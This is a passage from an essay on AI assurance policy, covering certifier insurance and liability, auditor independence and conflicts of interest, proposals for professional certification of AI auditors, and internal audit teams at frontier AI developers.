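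A troubling side effect of the ruling is that a notified body that looks less closely will find fewer signs it has to act on. Due diligence requires some minimum level of scrutiny, but lawmakers could make that minimum clearer by requiring a few specific checks in every assessment. Comparing dates and model identifiers would take little effort and would catch cases like this one.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover for personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' revenue. It covers damage caused by failures in the certification, not by defects in the client's products. This makes compensation more realistic, but the cost of cover for a client with billions in revenue could keep small certifiers out of the market. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect verifiers from most lawsuits, which could attract more of them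 but would give them less reason to be careful.

### The assessors of 2026

The rules for certifiers do not bind evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, or the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord. Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that because the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest, two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

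She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. These rules would favour accredited firms like hers, which sell such assessments, over evaluators that have never sought accreditation. Her diagnosis is still right, and she accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. Her remedies are less convincing on money, because none of them changes who pays the assessor. Gujarat's experience also suggests that qualifications without re-checks can achieve very little.

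Even the term "third party" is doubtful here. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company, and call those who do second parties. They acknowledge that the line is often blurred in practice. By their definition, an auditor that a company hires under the accord would be a second party.

Refusing the developer's money would make an evaluator only partly independent. An evaluator funded by grants has no fee to lose, but it still needs the developer's permission to see internal models and records, and the developer might not invite it back after a critical report. The developer may also control publication, as OpenAI did when it kept the right to redact METR and Redwood Research's summary of their summer pilot. An independence rule for AI assessors should therefore cover access and publication as well as payment. For example,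 an agreement could guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the assessor finds, and let the assessor report publicly that a required step was missing without revealing confidential details.

Strict independence rules are harder to apply because there are few evaluators. Frontier developers often want the evaluators who know most about dangerous capabilities to help design tests, and a two-year cooling-off period would bar those evaluators from auditing the results. One solution is to divide the work. An evaluator that helped design a biological test could stay out of the compliance review, while an accounting firm that had no part in the design checked whether staff had run the test on the right version of the model. That check depends much more on careful record-keeping than on knowledge of biology.

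### The case for a profession

Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify the professionals.

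The paper recommends certification in modular tracks, so that someone could qualify to assess financial software without also qualifying to assess social media. It also recommends standards for particular kinds of system and a strong ethical culture in the profession. Shared standards would help with omissions because auditors would look for the same things. At present, one auditor might consider a missing evaluation of the final model a serious failure while another doesn't think to ask about it.

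Some interviewees also found that standards narrow assessments in practice, since an auditor may check only what the standard lists. Others feared that certification would not make assessments consistent enough to be more effective, and Groves and colleagues conclude that it is "not a silver bullet". Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners think, but not whether certified auditors find more omissions. New York's experience also gives reason for doubt, because its enforcement staff already had a standard procedure and did not follow it.

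Professional training is also too slow for the White House accord, whose first external auditors will start work before any new profession exists.

### Auditors inside the company

A developer can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team that is separate from the product and safety teams and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have such a team. Internal auditors can see sensitive records without taking them outside the company, and they can follow a problem from one release to the next.

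The paper distinguishes three levels at which such a team could work. The last column applies them to the fictional developer.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What they might find in the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's abilities and safeguards | Whether the released model can help someone make a biological weapon |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | A release system that accepts a report on the wrong version |
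| Governance | Who decides, who can override a rule, and what reaches the board | A manager who can approve a release without the required test |

Governance-level audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but on their own they can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known security flaws. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed that omission.

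Timing is another difficulty. The paper cites an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could come after three releases. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take a lot of staff time. A rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks, too slow to stop a release planned for the following week. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they appear, would suit the fictional developer better because it could raise an alert as soon as someone requested a release without a matching evaluation.

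Internal auditors may not be independent, because they depend on the company for their salaries and careers. If the developer recruits them from its safety teams, they may also audit controls they helped to build. Reporting directly to the board and observing a cooling-off period reduce these risks, but outsiders may never see what the auditors find. Outsourcing the whole function looks more independent, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets, and the provider may want to sell the developer other services.

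Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive employed by the developer runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. This is probably the most practical choice for a developer with closely guarded models, provided the executive does not control everything the specialists see. The developer could let the specialists choose a random sample of the internal team's findings and check them against the original logs. Internal auditors who expected these checks would have good reason to open the evaluation report and see which model version it covered.
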